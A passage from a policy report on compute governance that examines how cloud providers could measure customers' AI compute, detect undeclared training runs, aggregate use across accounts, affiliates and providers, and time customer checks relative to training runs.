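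Power draw is a poor measure of compute if the customer might be hiding something. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work an operator could do without its power use looking suspicious. The energy needed per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of computation. In the worst case, based on measurements on A100s, the hidden work equalled 116% of everything the machine could have done in its declared format. (It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format.) The figure fell to 5.9% when the inspector had much more information and could rerun the declared work under the same conditions. A cloud provider that can read its chips' clock speeds is better placed than an outside inspector with only a power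 meter, but it would still need more than data on power use.

### Telling training from inference

A provider can apply a rule about total use with the FLOP estimate alone. For a rule about training runs, it also needs to know what the customer was doing, because 1,000 H100s could be used for a month to train a model or to answer users' questions.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the set-ups it sells that could train a leading model efficiently, and ignore customers who use anything else. It would then run known workloads on those set-ups and record how they behave. Training tends to keep the chips steadily busy, with regular exchanges of data between machines and little internet traffic, while activity from inference rises and falls with demand. The provider could use these differences to write simple rules or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort workloads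 into categories.

Customers would also declare what they planned to run. The provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's result and investigate if the two disagreed or the result was uncertain. This seems more workable than relying on the classifier alone, because a customer with an odd but innocent workload could explain it.

There is good evidence that training and inference differ physically. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference. Chips training a model together tend to reach peak power at the same moment.

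In an early study cited by Heim and colleagues, researchers distinguished between AI workloads from ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this result would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

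### Tests from 2026

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran the test closest to a provider's situation. They recorded nine standard measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. On chips that were not in its training data, it scored at least 99.4% when the work was undisguised.

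When few customers are training models, a classifier with a 3% false-alarm rate can flag more customers who aren't training than customers who are. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 customers, of whom ten are training models. The classifier would flag about ten of those and about 30 of the other 990, so three-quarters of the flagged customers wouldn't be training. The provider could reduce the errors by watching each customer for weeks and acting only on a consistent pattern, but that won't help with an unusual inference service that looks like training every day.

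Accuracy fell when customers disguised their work. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and retrained the classifier to recognize them. It learned to catch every disguise it had been shown, but caught only 43–87% of unfamiliar ones designed by someone who had studied an earlier version. Training spread across several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, although the biggest machines in the test had eight chips.

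Other researchers have measured electricity from outside the chip, which avoids relying on software that the customer might control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. After further training, it detected at least 99% of cases for three of four unfamiliar disguises. For the fourth, it detected 48–88%, rising to at least 98% with an extra rule for spotting when a model updates itself.

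Those disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so a customer using them would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many accelerator-hours to finish the same job. A customer who hides training from a classifier this way would therefore reach a boundary set in accelerator-hours earlier in the job.

A provider could instead record the customer's permitted work and flag anything that departs from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small model. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but at that rate 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour.

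The method also depends heavily on the original recording. When Kimpson left out the chip's idle periods, the monitor flagged almost all idle time as suspicious. When the recording included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training with no sign of failure. A cloud provider would probably have to make new recordings whenever a customer changed its software, which many customers do every week.

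A power meter for a whole building would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the rhythm of training, in which thousands of chips compute and then exchange data about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. But the power data was simulated, because companies keep real measurements private. Other regular workloads, including some kinds of bulk inference, could also trigger the detector. A meter on a shared building also would not show which customer was training.

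### The proposal for twice-yearly reports

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes making this kind of accounting a routine report. Twice a year, a cloud provider would send BIS or an accredited auditor the total FLOP used by each customer, supported by billing and utilization records. The proposal is for foreign providers that buy American chips, in case BIS limits how much compute they may sell to certain customers. To keep the work manageable, the reports could cover only customers above a set number of accelerator-hours in a quarter, in countries where the risk of prohibited uses is high.

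The provider would apply the formula above to each customer's jobs. If it couldn't measure utilization, it could use a default figure or infer one from power draw. It would then add up the results and compare the total with the accelerator-hours it had billed.

An auditor could use the same comparison to find mistakes. For the customer with 1,000 H100s, a reported total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days would be impossible in 16-bit arithmetic, so the auditor would ask whether the customer had used 8-bit arithmetic or more chips. A total of 10^23 FLOP would imply about 4% utilization, and the auditor would ask why the customer had paid for chips it barely used.

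Both sets of figures in this check come from the provider, so a dishonest provider could leave a customer out of the billing records and the report, and the totals would still agree. To catch this, the auditor would need an independent count of the chips in the building. The auditor could then check that the hours sold, the hours the provider used itself and the idle hours added up to the hours available.

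BIS has some of the necessary information in export filings, but the auditor would still have to confirm that the chips were there and working. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors alleged that smugglers had shown inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. They rate compute audits as only moderately effective, and there is no system yet for accrediting auditors.

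They were also writing before the November 2026 remote-access rule, which limits TPP rather than FLOP. To check compliance with that rule, an auditor would need the allocation logs to see how many chips covered customers had at any one time. The auditor couldn't tell from a six-month FLOP total whether a customer had exceeded the limit for a day.

### Where the provider sees less

On an ordinary cloud machine, the provider's management software runs underneath the customer's. With bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole machine and controls all the software on it. The provider can still bill for the hours and monitor the network, but Heim and colleagues note that utilization counters become difficult to collect. Even if the customer agreed to send the readings, it could falsify them. For 1,000 bare-metal H100s, the provider might know only that the customer used at most 5.1 × 10^24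 FLOP in 30 days.

Confidential computing keeps the customer's code and data in a sealed part of the chip that the provider cannot read. The provider knows which machines it rented out and for how long, so it can still count accelerator-hours. The technology might eventually improve measurement, because a customer could use it to prove how much compute a training run had taken without revealing the model. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

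When a distributor resells compute through its own account, the cloud company may see 1,000 chips in use without knowing whether they serve one company or fifty. Its total is correct for the distributor but could be far too high for any one of the distributor's customers. Only the distributor's records would show how much each customer used.

In a shared model service, many customers send questions to a model running on the same chips, so no customer has accelerator-hours of its own. Customers usually pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and the service could estimate each customer's compute at roughly two operations per model parameter for every token. A billion tokens from a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 100 hours on one H100 at 40% utilization. Heim and colleagues exclude these services from their definition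 of a compute provider. If the service rents its chips from a cloud company, that company can measure only the service's total compute.

Meters built into chips could remove some of these gaps. Ansari describes designs that would count operations and resist tampering. One would put as many as 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors. But nobody has built a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the chips were in use.

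### A unit for the legal boundary

Accelerator-hours, weighted by chip speed, seem to be the best unit for a legal threshold on use over time. Providers already record them, and an auditor can check them against the number of chips in the data center. They also work for bare-metal rental and confidential computing, where FLOP estimates may be very unreliable.

TPP would be a convenient weight for chip-hours. An hour on an A100, which has a TPP of about 5,000, would count as a little under a third of an hour on an H100. The provider would not need to know which number format the customer uses, because switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed and halves the bit length, leaving TPP unchanged.

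The drawback of this simplicity is that a customer with idle chips would reach the boundary as quickly as one using them fully. The law could let such a customer show, with utilization records, that it had done much less computation. Regulators could still derive the boundary from a FLOP figure, as long as they published the conversion.

### A field test of the error rate

A threshold based on total hours would not need a classifier to tell training from inference. If lawmakers wanted to treat the two differently, they would first need to know how often providers mistake one for the other in real customers' workloads.

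Several providers could run a trial with customers who agreed to take part. It would cover different chips, clusters of thousands of accelerators, and both ordinary and bare-metal machines. An outside team would add its own training runs, some of them disguised, without telling the people operating the classifier. The researchers would then compare the classifier's results with detailed records of what each customer had run. They would also compare the providers' FLOP estimates with totals they had checked themselves, because the FLOP counts from training software can be very wrong.

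The most useful result would be the number of false alarms per customer per month, since a regulator would act on a customer rather than a 30-second reading. If 250 customers took part for a year and the classifier never wrongly flagged any of them, the researchers could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000 customer-months. That assumes each month is independent, but a customer's workload often stays much the same from month to month, so the trial would probably need more customers. Even at one in 1,000, a provider with 5,000 customers would wrongly flag about five every month.

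## Can use be added up across accounts, affiliates and providers?

A provider can count the accelerator-hours on each account almost exactly. But a tier boundary applies to a customer, and one customer may have several accounts, own several companies or rent from several providers. A provider can usually tell which accounts belong to the same company. Grouping companies under one owner is harder, because the law has several competing tests of common ownership. No single provider has the records needed to add up a customer's use across providers.

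### Several accounts of one customer

Large companies usually group their own accounts into an organization with a single bill, and this is the best link between accounts. AWS already applies some limits to the whole organization, such as its cap of 256 machines in short reservations. A contract is nearly as useful for linking accounts, because it names the legal entity that has to pay.

For accounts opened separately online, the provider has to link them using the details it collects at signup and during use. A tax number identifies one company. A payment card is weaker evidence, since a web agency may pay for 30 clients' accounts with the same card. An IP address is weaker still, since a whole university may share one. Egan and Heim think providers probably already look for single customers behind several accounts, to stop people getting around their terms.

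A rule could treat a shared tax number or contract as proof that two accounts belong together, and a shared card or device as a reason to ask whether they do. Automatically merging accounts that share a card or device would combine the agency's 30 clients into one customer and might put every client over the boundary.

Resellers can make unrelated customers look linked and can hide the links between one customer's accounts. When the account is in the customer's name but the reseller pays, unrelated customers share billing details. When the reseller owns the account, the provider may not know the customers' names. If the limit is one million accelerator-hours in 90 days and a reseller has 50 customers who each use 30,000, the reseller's account shows 1.5 million hours, although each customer has used only 3% of the limit. If another company rents 600,000 hours directly and 600,000 through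 the reseller, it has passed the limit, but neither the provider's records nor the reseller's show it.

The provider therefore needs a list of the distributor's larger customers. Egan and Heim suggest that, where relevant, providers investigate sublessors, companies that rent compute and then rent it out to others. US rules on chip sales offer a possible standard for how hard the provider must try to get this information. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the companies that build its servers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Warning signs create a duty to inquire, and a seller can't protect itself by avoiding the information. A cloud company that told its distributors never to mention their customers would fail that standard, while one that asked and received a convincing false answer would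 probably meet it.

### Several companies under one owner

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions, treats a business as sanctioned if sanctioned people or companies together own at least half of it. OFAC's *Featured FAQs* explain that ownership through another company counts if the sanctioned owners hold at least half of that company.

BIS tried to bring the same test into export controls. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule, extended the restrictions on Entity List companies to any foreign company in which they hold 50% or more. Previously, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those by name. BIS said this encouraged listed companies to set up new subsidiaries.

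In one of BIS's examples, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the restrictions apply to C. The restrictions also apply to Company D, because C owns half of it, even though the two listed companies' combined share of D is only 25%.

The affiliates rule is not in force in December 2026, so the older test of legal separateness applies. The United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as one of several concessions in trade talks with China, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The suspension covers companies from every country. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged it to 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates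 Rule* (2026) presented as part of the same truce. Because the suspension resulted from a trade negotiation, it is not evidence that the 50% test works badly.

Anti-money-laundering rules use a lower figure because they are meant to identify the people behind a company. Under the US test, which the 2024 proposal on cloud customers also used, a beneficial owner is someone who owns at least 25% of a company or has "substantial control" over it. A test based only on control would have no ownership threshold and would depend on who appoints the board and makes the decisions.

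### One chain, four answers

Suppose a founder owns 60% of a company called Alder, Alder owns 50% of Birch, and Birch owns 50% of Cedar. An outside investor owns the other half of Birch, appoints most of its board and runs Cedar through Birch. Small shareholders own the rest of Alder and Cedar. Each of the three companies uses 400,000 accelerator-hours in the same 90 days, equivalent to about 185 H100s running continuously. The limit is one million accelerator-hours.

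Multiplying the stakes down the chain gives the founder 60% of Alder, 30% of Birch and 15% of Cedar. The table shows which companies' hours count towards the founder's total under an adapted version of each test.

| Test | Companies counted with the founder | Accelerator-hours | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal separateness | None, since each company stands alone | 400,000 each | No |
| Control | Alder | 400,000 | No |
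| 25% ownership or substantial control | Alder and Birch | 800,000 | No |
| 50% ownership at every link | Alder, Birch and Cedar | 1.2 million | Yes |

The 50% test gives the highest total here, even though 50% sounds stricter than 25%, because each link of at least 50% counts in full, while the founder's multiplied share shrinks at every step. If the founder instead held a direct stake of 30% in each company, only the 25% test would group them.

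The investor's total is 800,000 hours under the control, 25% and 50% tests, because Birch and Cedar count towards it in each case. Under the 50% test, those two companies count towards both the founder and the investor. This overlap is harmless for sanctions, because one sanctioned owner is enough for the restrictions to apply. With a compute limit, however, the same hours from a joint venture could put two unrelated groups over the limit. A regulator might accept that, because either parent could be using the results.

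Combining the stakes of unrelated owners makes less sense for a compute limit than for the Entity List. In BIS's example, the 35% and 15% owners are both on the list, so it doesn't matter which of them benefits. But a provider adding up compute has to assign Company C's hours to somebody, and neither owner has a majority. It would be simpler to combine stakes only when the owners act together.

The 25% test has a different drawback, which is that it can count separate companies as one customer. A venture capital fund might own 30% of each of ten competing AI start-ups. If each start-up used 120,000 hours, a 25% test extended to funds would treat them as a single customer using 1.2 million hours. The test is useful for identifying a company's major owners, but it is too broad for deciding which companies to treat as one customer.

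### Ownership, control and the duty to find out

A control test would separate the start-ups correctly, but it is hard to apply from documents. The ultimate-parent test in the November 2026 remote-access rule is similarly hard to apply to companies like Birch, which has two equal owners and no obvious parent. An ownership percentage is easier to check if the ownership records are available and accurate.

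US sanctions practice now considers both ownership and control. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes guidance from March 2026 in which OFAC kept its 50% test but told businesses to look at who really controls and benefits from an asset. OFAC was already enforcing sanctions this way. In 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a venture capital firm, about $216 million for managing investments for a sanctioned Russian billionaire. The firm had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked, because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC rejected that opinion because the firm's senior managers had dealt with the billionaire personally and knew he still had an interest.

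A control test is fair when the business has met the person in charge. A cloud provider's sales team may have met the founder behind a large contract. The provider will know much less about a company that rented 185 chips through a website, so holding it to the same standard would punish it for lacking information.

The BIS affiliates rule would have been much stricter than a knowledge standard, because exporters would have been liable for breaches even if they did not know about the ownership. An exporter that knew a listed company had a stake, but not how large it was, would have had to find out, obtain a licence or find an exception. BIS also treated large minority stakes and shared board members as warning signs. It estimated that this extension of the Entity List would produce only 170 more licence applications a year, but exporters would have had to check many more customers than that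 to identify which transactions needed a licence.

If a provider wrongly groups two companies when assigning tiers, the companies face some extra questions rather than a ban, so the grouping test can be broader than a sanctions test without doing much damage. A workable rule might presume that companies with a common owner of 50% or more are one customer, but let them show that they operate separately. It might also group companies below 50% when the provider knows that one person runs them. Customers would declare their group when they first request accelerators, and the provider would verify the declaration as the group's total compute use rose.

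Verification would still have gaps. Avellar and Grunewald recommend commercial services that trace ownership through company filings, but note that a service with old or missing data may miss complicated ownership structures. Heim and colleagues warn that AI tools could make convincing fake business documents, so providers should check what customers send against official registers where these exist.

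The provider would also have to base Egan and Heim's warnings, at 50% and 80% of the limit, on the whole group's combined use. Alder, Birch and Cedar each stop at 40%, so none would trigger a warning alone, even though together they reach 120%.

### The period over which use adds up

A rule that defines the group must also set the aggregation window, the period over which the group's use is added up. Now suppose one parent owns all three companies outright. The first uses its 400,000 hours in November, the second in December and the third in January, each at a steady rate. The limit is one million hours under every method in the table.

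| Method | Hours counted | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 800,000 in the first year, 400,000 in the second | No |
| Rolling 90 days | One million by 16 January | Yes, from 16 January |
| Per project, if the three companies share one | 1.2 million | Yes, from 16 January |
| Per project, if each company has its own | 400,000 each | No |

A calendar year is the easiest period to explain and to match with invoices, but whether customers cross the limit then depends on when their work starts. If the same companies had begun in October, all 1.2 million hours would have fallen in one year, and they would have crossed the limit in December. A year is also about four times as long as 90 days, so a regulator using it would probably raise the limit to around four million hours. The group could then do all its work in three months and stay far below that limit.

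With a rolling window, the provider calculates each day how much a customer has used over the previous 90 days. Software can do this easily, and the total does not reset at the start of a new year. However, a customer can stay below the limit by spreading use evenly over time. One million H100-hours in 90 days equals 463 H100s running continuously, so a customer running 450 would never reach the limit. That customer would still use 3.9 million H100-hours a year and, at 40% utilization, perform 10^25 FLOP in about 21 months.

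A second, longer window would catch that customer. For example, the rule could set limits of one million hours in 90 days and two million in 12 months. The 12-month limit would apply to anyone averaging more than about 228 H100s over the year. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest periods of different lengths, with a quarter for rented accelerator-hours and 12 months for chip purchases, but they leave the amounts to regulators.

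A per-project count comes closest to measuring what most people worry about, the compute that goes into one model. It has no time limit, so a slow project eventually counts in full, and it could include work shared by partners with no common owner. But a provider doesn't know where one project ends and another begins. It would have to rely on the customer's description, and developers often reuse experiments, data and parts of old models. Providers would therefore do better to ask for the count from customers who have already crossed a time-based limit than to use it to find those customers.

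Banks combine a fixed time window with a rule on linked transactions. To apply the $10,000 reporting rule, a US bank separately totals a person's cash deposits and withdrawals during one business day. It treats several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person, even if they go through different branches. International standards for one-off customers are less mechanical, and cover a series of smaller transactions that appear linked. US law also makes it a crime to break up transactions to avoid a report, even if they are spread over several days.

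A cloud rule could borrow both parts. The provider would calculate the 90-day total automatically, and would also combine use outside that window if it knew the work belonged together. A one-day window is too short for compute, since even 10,000 H100s provide only 240,000 GPU-hours in a day. The rule would also need to define linked use, because nearly everything a company does with AI is linked in some sense. The definition might cover work on the same model, or work under contracts the customer negotiated together.

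The rule would also have to deal with takeovers. If a company that has used 700,000 hours buys one that has used 400,000, their combined total passes one million even if neither rents another chip. Counting only hours used after the takeover would let the new group start again from a low figure. Counting the full 90 days would be more accurate, but the provider should allow time to finish the checks before it cuts off access.

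### Several providers

All of this can work within one provider. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to detect a training run spread across a single provider's data centres, because the provider can see its own infrastructure and customers. The remote-access rule goes somewhat further by adding up capacity across linked data centres, but it includes no system for combining the records of unconnected providers. Ansari says the main difficulty with customer checks, which are otherwise technically simple, is coordination between providers.

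Heim and colleagues argue that a high threshold partly solves the problem. If the threshold is just above the compute used for the largest existing models, and each new generation needs about ten times as much, a developer would have to divide its next model among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Few providers have enough chips, and training a model across that many would be slow and hard to hide.

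That argument is fairly convincing for the very largest training runs but doesn't help much with a boundary set well below the frontier. A customer that needs 1.2 million hours will stay below a limit of one million at each provider if it splits its business between two, as many companies do for price or reliability. The argument also assumes that the chips have to work together on one model, which isn't true of separate experiments or inference.

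Avellar and Grunewald think compute audits would probably need a platform on which cloud providers share information. Their model is section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects banks from liability when they tell each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Cloud companies already exchange some customer information to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, according to Heim and colleagues.

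The comparison with banks is imperfect because section 314(b) is for sharing suspicions, while a compute platform would have to handle routine totals for customers who had done nothing suspicious. It would also need records of fairly small customers. If three providers each supplied 400,000 hours to the same company, but shared details only of customers above Egan and Heim's first warning level of 50% of the limit, none of them would report the company. Lowering the level to 10% would catch it, but would also cover any customer using 46 H100s for 90 days. That costs about $295,000 at $2.95 an hour, which an ordinary start-up might spend.

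Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that compares providers' customer lists and reveals only the entries they share. This would find a shared customer but would not add up its hours, which would require a further calculation combining the providers' encrypted totals. That calculation should reveal only whether the combined total crosses a threshold, because a provider that knew the total was 1.2 million hours could subtract its own 400,000 and learn how much its rivals had sold.

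The lists also have to use the same identifiers. A company registration number would work for one company with three providers. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each used a different provider, their registration numbers would differ, so the providers would have to compare verified owners instead. They would have to verify those owners while each company was still at 40% of the limit, which would bring back much of the cost of identifying smaller customers.

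Antitrust law is another obstacle, since it restricts what competitors may tell each other. Egan and Heim see a somewhat encouraging precedent in a statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They want the two agencies to publish similar guidance for compute, or Congress to protect the sharing by law. The precedent seems weaker than they suggest, because competitors learn little about a company's sales from a warning about malicious software, while their sales teams would find a list of its large customers and their usage very valuable.

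Providers could send their figures to a government agency or an independent body to add up, rather than share them with competitors. The twice-yearly reports that Avellar and Grunewald propose could be used for this, but they would be too slow for a 90-day limit because a customer could start and finish its work before the first report arrived. Monthly totals for customers above 10% of the limit would be quick enough for most cases, though they would give the agency a detailed picture of many companies' AI spending.

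Privacy law makes it harder to add up use across borders. A company's accelerator-hours are not usually personal data, but its owners' names and identity numbers are. Heim and colleagues point out that the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. They suggest that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that the two governments could then exchange some of the information. For the total to be right, both governments would have to use the same ownership test and the same time window. Otherwise, one government could count Alder, Birch and Cedar as a single customer while the other counted them as three.

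## Should the check come before a training run or after the compute is used?

Even with a rule on whose hours count and over what period, the provider has to know when to start the closer checks. It could start them when a customer asks for quota or a reservation, when the customer signs a contract, when its running total passes a warning level, or after the work is finished. If the provider waits, it learns more about how the customer uses the chips but can prevent less.

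| Trigger | What the provider knows | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Request for quota or a reservation | Type and number of chips, sometimes the dates and a brief purpose | The whole run |
| Signed contract | Number of chips, dates, price and the company that has to pay | The whole run, if the check ends before delivery |
| Use passing a warning level | Hours used so far and the current rate | The rest of the run |
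| Report after the fact | Total hours and the pattern of use | Later work on the same provider's machines |

A late report still has some value. Heim and colleagues point out that usage records link activity to real companies and help investigators trace an incident. But by then the customer may have copied the finished model to its own machines, where the provider can't reach it. California's SB 1047 tied the operator's duties to the compute a customer used, which allowed the operator to ask its first questions near the end of a run.

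### How quickly a run reaches the limit

At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. With 10,000 H100s, it takes about 293 days. The table shows how much time a warning at a tenth of the limit would leave, and when a provider would have to start a 30-day review.

| H100s | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Days left after a 10% warning | Latest start for a 30-day review |
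|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 26 | Before the run begins |
| 32,500 | 90 | 81 | Day 60 |
| 10,000 | 293 | 263 | Day 263 |

Monthly bills are too slow for the largest customer. If its run starts on 1 March, it reaches the limit on 30 March, and the provider sends the March bill in April. The customer with 10,000 chips, however, would receive nine monthly bills before reaching the limit. A daily total of compute used would avoid the delay.

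Legal reporting deadlines can also be too late. Under the 2024 BIS proposal, a report through a foreign reseller could reach the Commerce Department 30 days after the transaction. That would still be before the training run if the customer signed the contract months ahead, but a run on 100,000 chips that started the day they were ordered would already be over.

A warning based on days remaining would work better than one based on a percentage of the limit. The provider could start the review when a customer is 60 days from the limit at its current rate of use. For the customer with 10,000 H100s, the review would start on day 233, at about 80% of the limit. The customer with 100,000 H100s is within 60 days of the limit from the start, so the provider would have to review it before switching the machines on.

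The forecast fails if the customer suddenly speeds up. Suppose it runs 10,000 H100s for 200 days and then adds 90,000 more. By then it has used 68% of the limit, and it would use the rest in about nine days. The provider therefore has to redo the forecast before it delivers extra chips. Egan and Heim similarly suggest reassessing a customer whose purchase goes beyond the stated project.

### Why large customers book early

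Checking customers before they sign a contract gives the provider the most time when they order long before they need the chips, as many must. According to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026), Amazon's chief executive said AWS had sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027 and allocated part of 2028. At CoreWeave, the value of signed but undelivered work rose from $15 billion to $66.8 billion during 2025, and the average contract lengthened by a year.

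The newest chips often come with long commitments. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) quotes Aran Khanna as saying that customers must sign up for two years and pay 25–30% upfront to get Nvidia's B300. Khanna's company insures cloud commitments, so he has an interest in making them sound risky. But Crusoe, a specialist AI cloud company, also rents out the main data-centre version of the H100, and newer chips such as the B300, only under a negotiated fixed-term contract (Desai, *GPU Quota vs Capacity*).

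Existing booking procedures leave time for a check. AWS's general scheme lets customers book machines between 5 and 120 days ahead, and its *Concepts for Amazon EC2 Capacity Reservations* advises booking at least 56 days ahead. AWS usually takes up to five days to assess a request. The factors it lists are expected supply, the size of the request, how early it arrived and how long the customer will commit, and none of them concerns who the customer is. A provider could check ownership during the same five days, and a customer who booked 56 days ahead would leave another seven weeks for difficult cases.

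Google handles large clusters through its sales staff. Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team* lists what the customer must provide, including the machine type, number of machines, location and dates, but not the purpose of the work or the customer's owners. The account team uses these details to draft a request, which Google approves within minutes of the customer submitting it. The check would therefore have to happen while the account team was preparing the draft.

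Long lead times may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips, and a provider with idle machines can deliver much sooner. Some large contracts already run for only a few months. The investment newsletter *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites CoreWeave contracts of three to six months that bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt. Five-year contracts bring in between a quarter and just under half of that.

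Three months is long enough for a 10^26-FLOP run. A provider with idle chips and a customer willing to pay two to four times the long-term price has little reason to wait for a review. A rule that relied on contracts would have to forbid delivery until the check is complete, rather than assume a slow sales process.

### Customers who grow into a tier without a contract

Other customers build up their use through standard online orders. Whether they matter depends on how high the tier boundary is set, because providers limit how much anyone can order this way.

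AWS customers can now place larger orders. The longest they could reserve a block of accelerators was 28 days, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks expands to new regions* (2024). The maximum is now 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. A customer that reserved the maximum of 2,048 H100s for 182 days could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. At AWS's price of $5.19 an hour per H100, this would cost about $46 million, and the customer would not have to negotiate a contract.

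An order of that size falls far short of 10^26 FLOP, so a provider that sets its boundary there could rely mainly on contracts. But the same chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 143 days and 10^23 FLOP in about 34 hours. Since some blocks start almost immediately, a provider with a boundary of 10^23 FLOP would have less than two days to identify the customer, even if it started checking when the order arrived.

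Google also takes online orders for up to 80 accelerator machines per request, for up to 90 days. A full order of machines with eight H100s each would come to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, Google reviews these orders within a minute, but the machines can't start until at least 87 hours after the request. That would be enough time for a simple check of a company register, but probably not to trace a chain of foreign owners.

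Neither company requires accelerator quota for these reservations, so a check tied to quota requests would miss them. A better check would run automatically on every order. The provider would multiply the number of chips by the length of the reservation, add the customer's recent use, and hold the order if the total passed the boundary. Small orders would still go through immediately.

Quota requests are more useful for customers who rent on demand. Crusoe asks them for the organization's name, the type and number of chips, and a brief description of the use. These requests can also come early. A Microsoft support-forum thread, *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*, includes advice to ask for quota one to three months ahead. But a customer that already has enough quota can keep renting for years without making another request, so the provider also has to track the customer's running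 total of compute.

### Checking customers who never use the capacity

A check required before a training run will also apply to customers who never start one. Desai compares quota to a credit card limit and notes that a customer with quota for 128 H100s may be unable to start a single machine because none is available.

A reservation is a better guide than quota because it has an end date, so the provider can calculate the most compute a customer could use. For example, 10,000 H100s reserved for 60 days would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, and only about 5 × 10^25 at their full 16-bit peak. The provider can usually rule out a 10^26 FLOP run without asking the customer anything. Quota has no end date, so a customer with almost any amount of it could eventually pass the limit.

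Customers may still not use the compute they reserve. AWS lets customers cancel advance reservations under its general scheme, sometimes for a charge (*Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation*, 2026). Customers can't cancel Google's negotiated reservations after a certain point and must pay whether or not they use the machines, so payment doesn't prove use.

Suppose 100 customers have enough quota to pass the limit within a year, 20 of them reserve enough compute to pass it, and 12 of those 20 do. If the provider reviews customers when they request quota, it will review 88 who never pass the limit, compared with eight if it waits until they reserve compute. It could wait longer and review only customers close to the limit, but a customer with 100,000 chips might finish its training run before the review is done.

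The eight extra reviews seem worthwhile for very large reservations. An unnecessary review takes staff time and annoys a customer, but a late one may come after a dangerous model has left the provider's servers. Judging by the numbers, a much lighter check makes more sense at the quota stage, such as the short form Crusoe already uses. The balance would change if a low tier boundary brought in thousands of reservations, most from ordinary companies.

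### Access while the review is under way

A provider could let the customer start work before the review is finished. The risk depends on how fast the customer uses compute. During a 20-day review, a customer with 10,000 H100s would use about 7% of a 10^26 FLOP limit, but one with 100,000 would use 68%.

The provider could give the faster customer only 10,000 chips at first. That would return the figure to 7%, but the other 90,000 chips would sit idle for 20 days, at a cost of about $127 million at $2.95 an hour. Provisional access therefore suits customers who grow slowly. For the fastest ones, completing the review before the start date is much cheaper.

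Customers in a hurry could apply for clearance before choosing a provider or a start date. The clearance might last a year and cover a stated amount of compute, with a new review if the customer's owners changed or it wanted more compute. Much of the paperwork should be ready because, as Egan and Heim note, companies already give their banks similar information about identity and ownership, but verifying it could still take a long time.

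The November 2026 remote-access rule requires suppliers to ask their questions before new chips ship, but gives existing services 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster also note a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way.

The 90 days make sense for operators who signed contracts under the old rules, but would be very generous as a general model for provisional access. In that time, a customer with 100,000 H100s could run three times as many operations as a 10^26 limit allows.

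### Stopping a run midway

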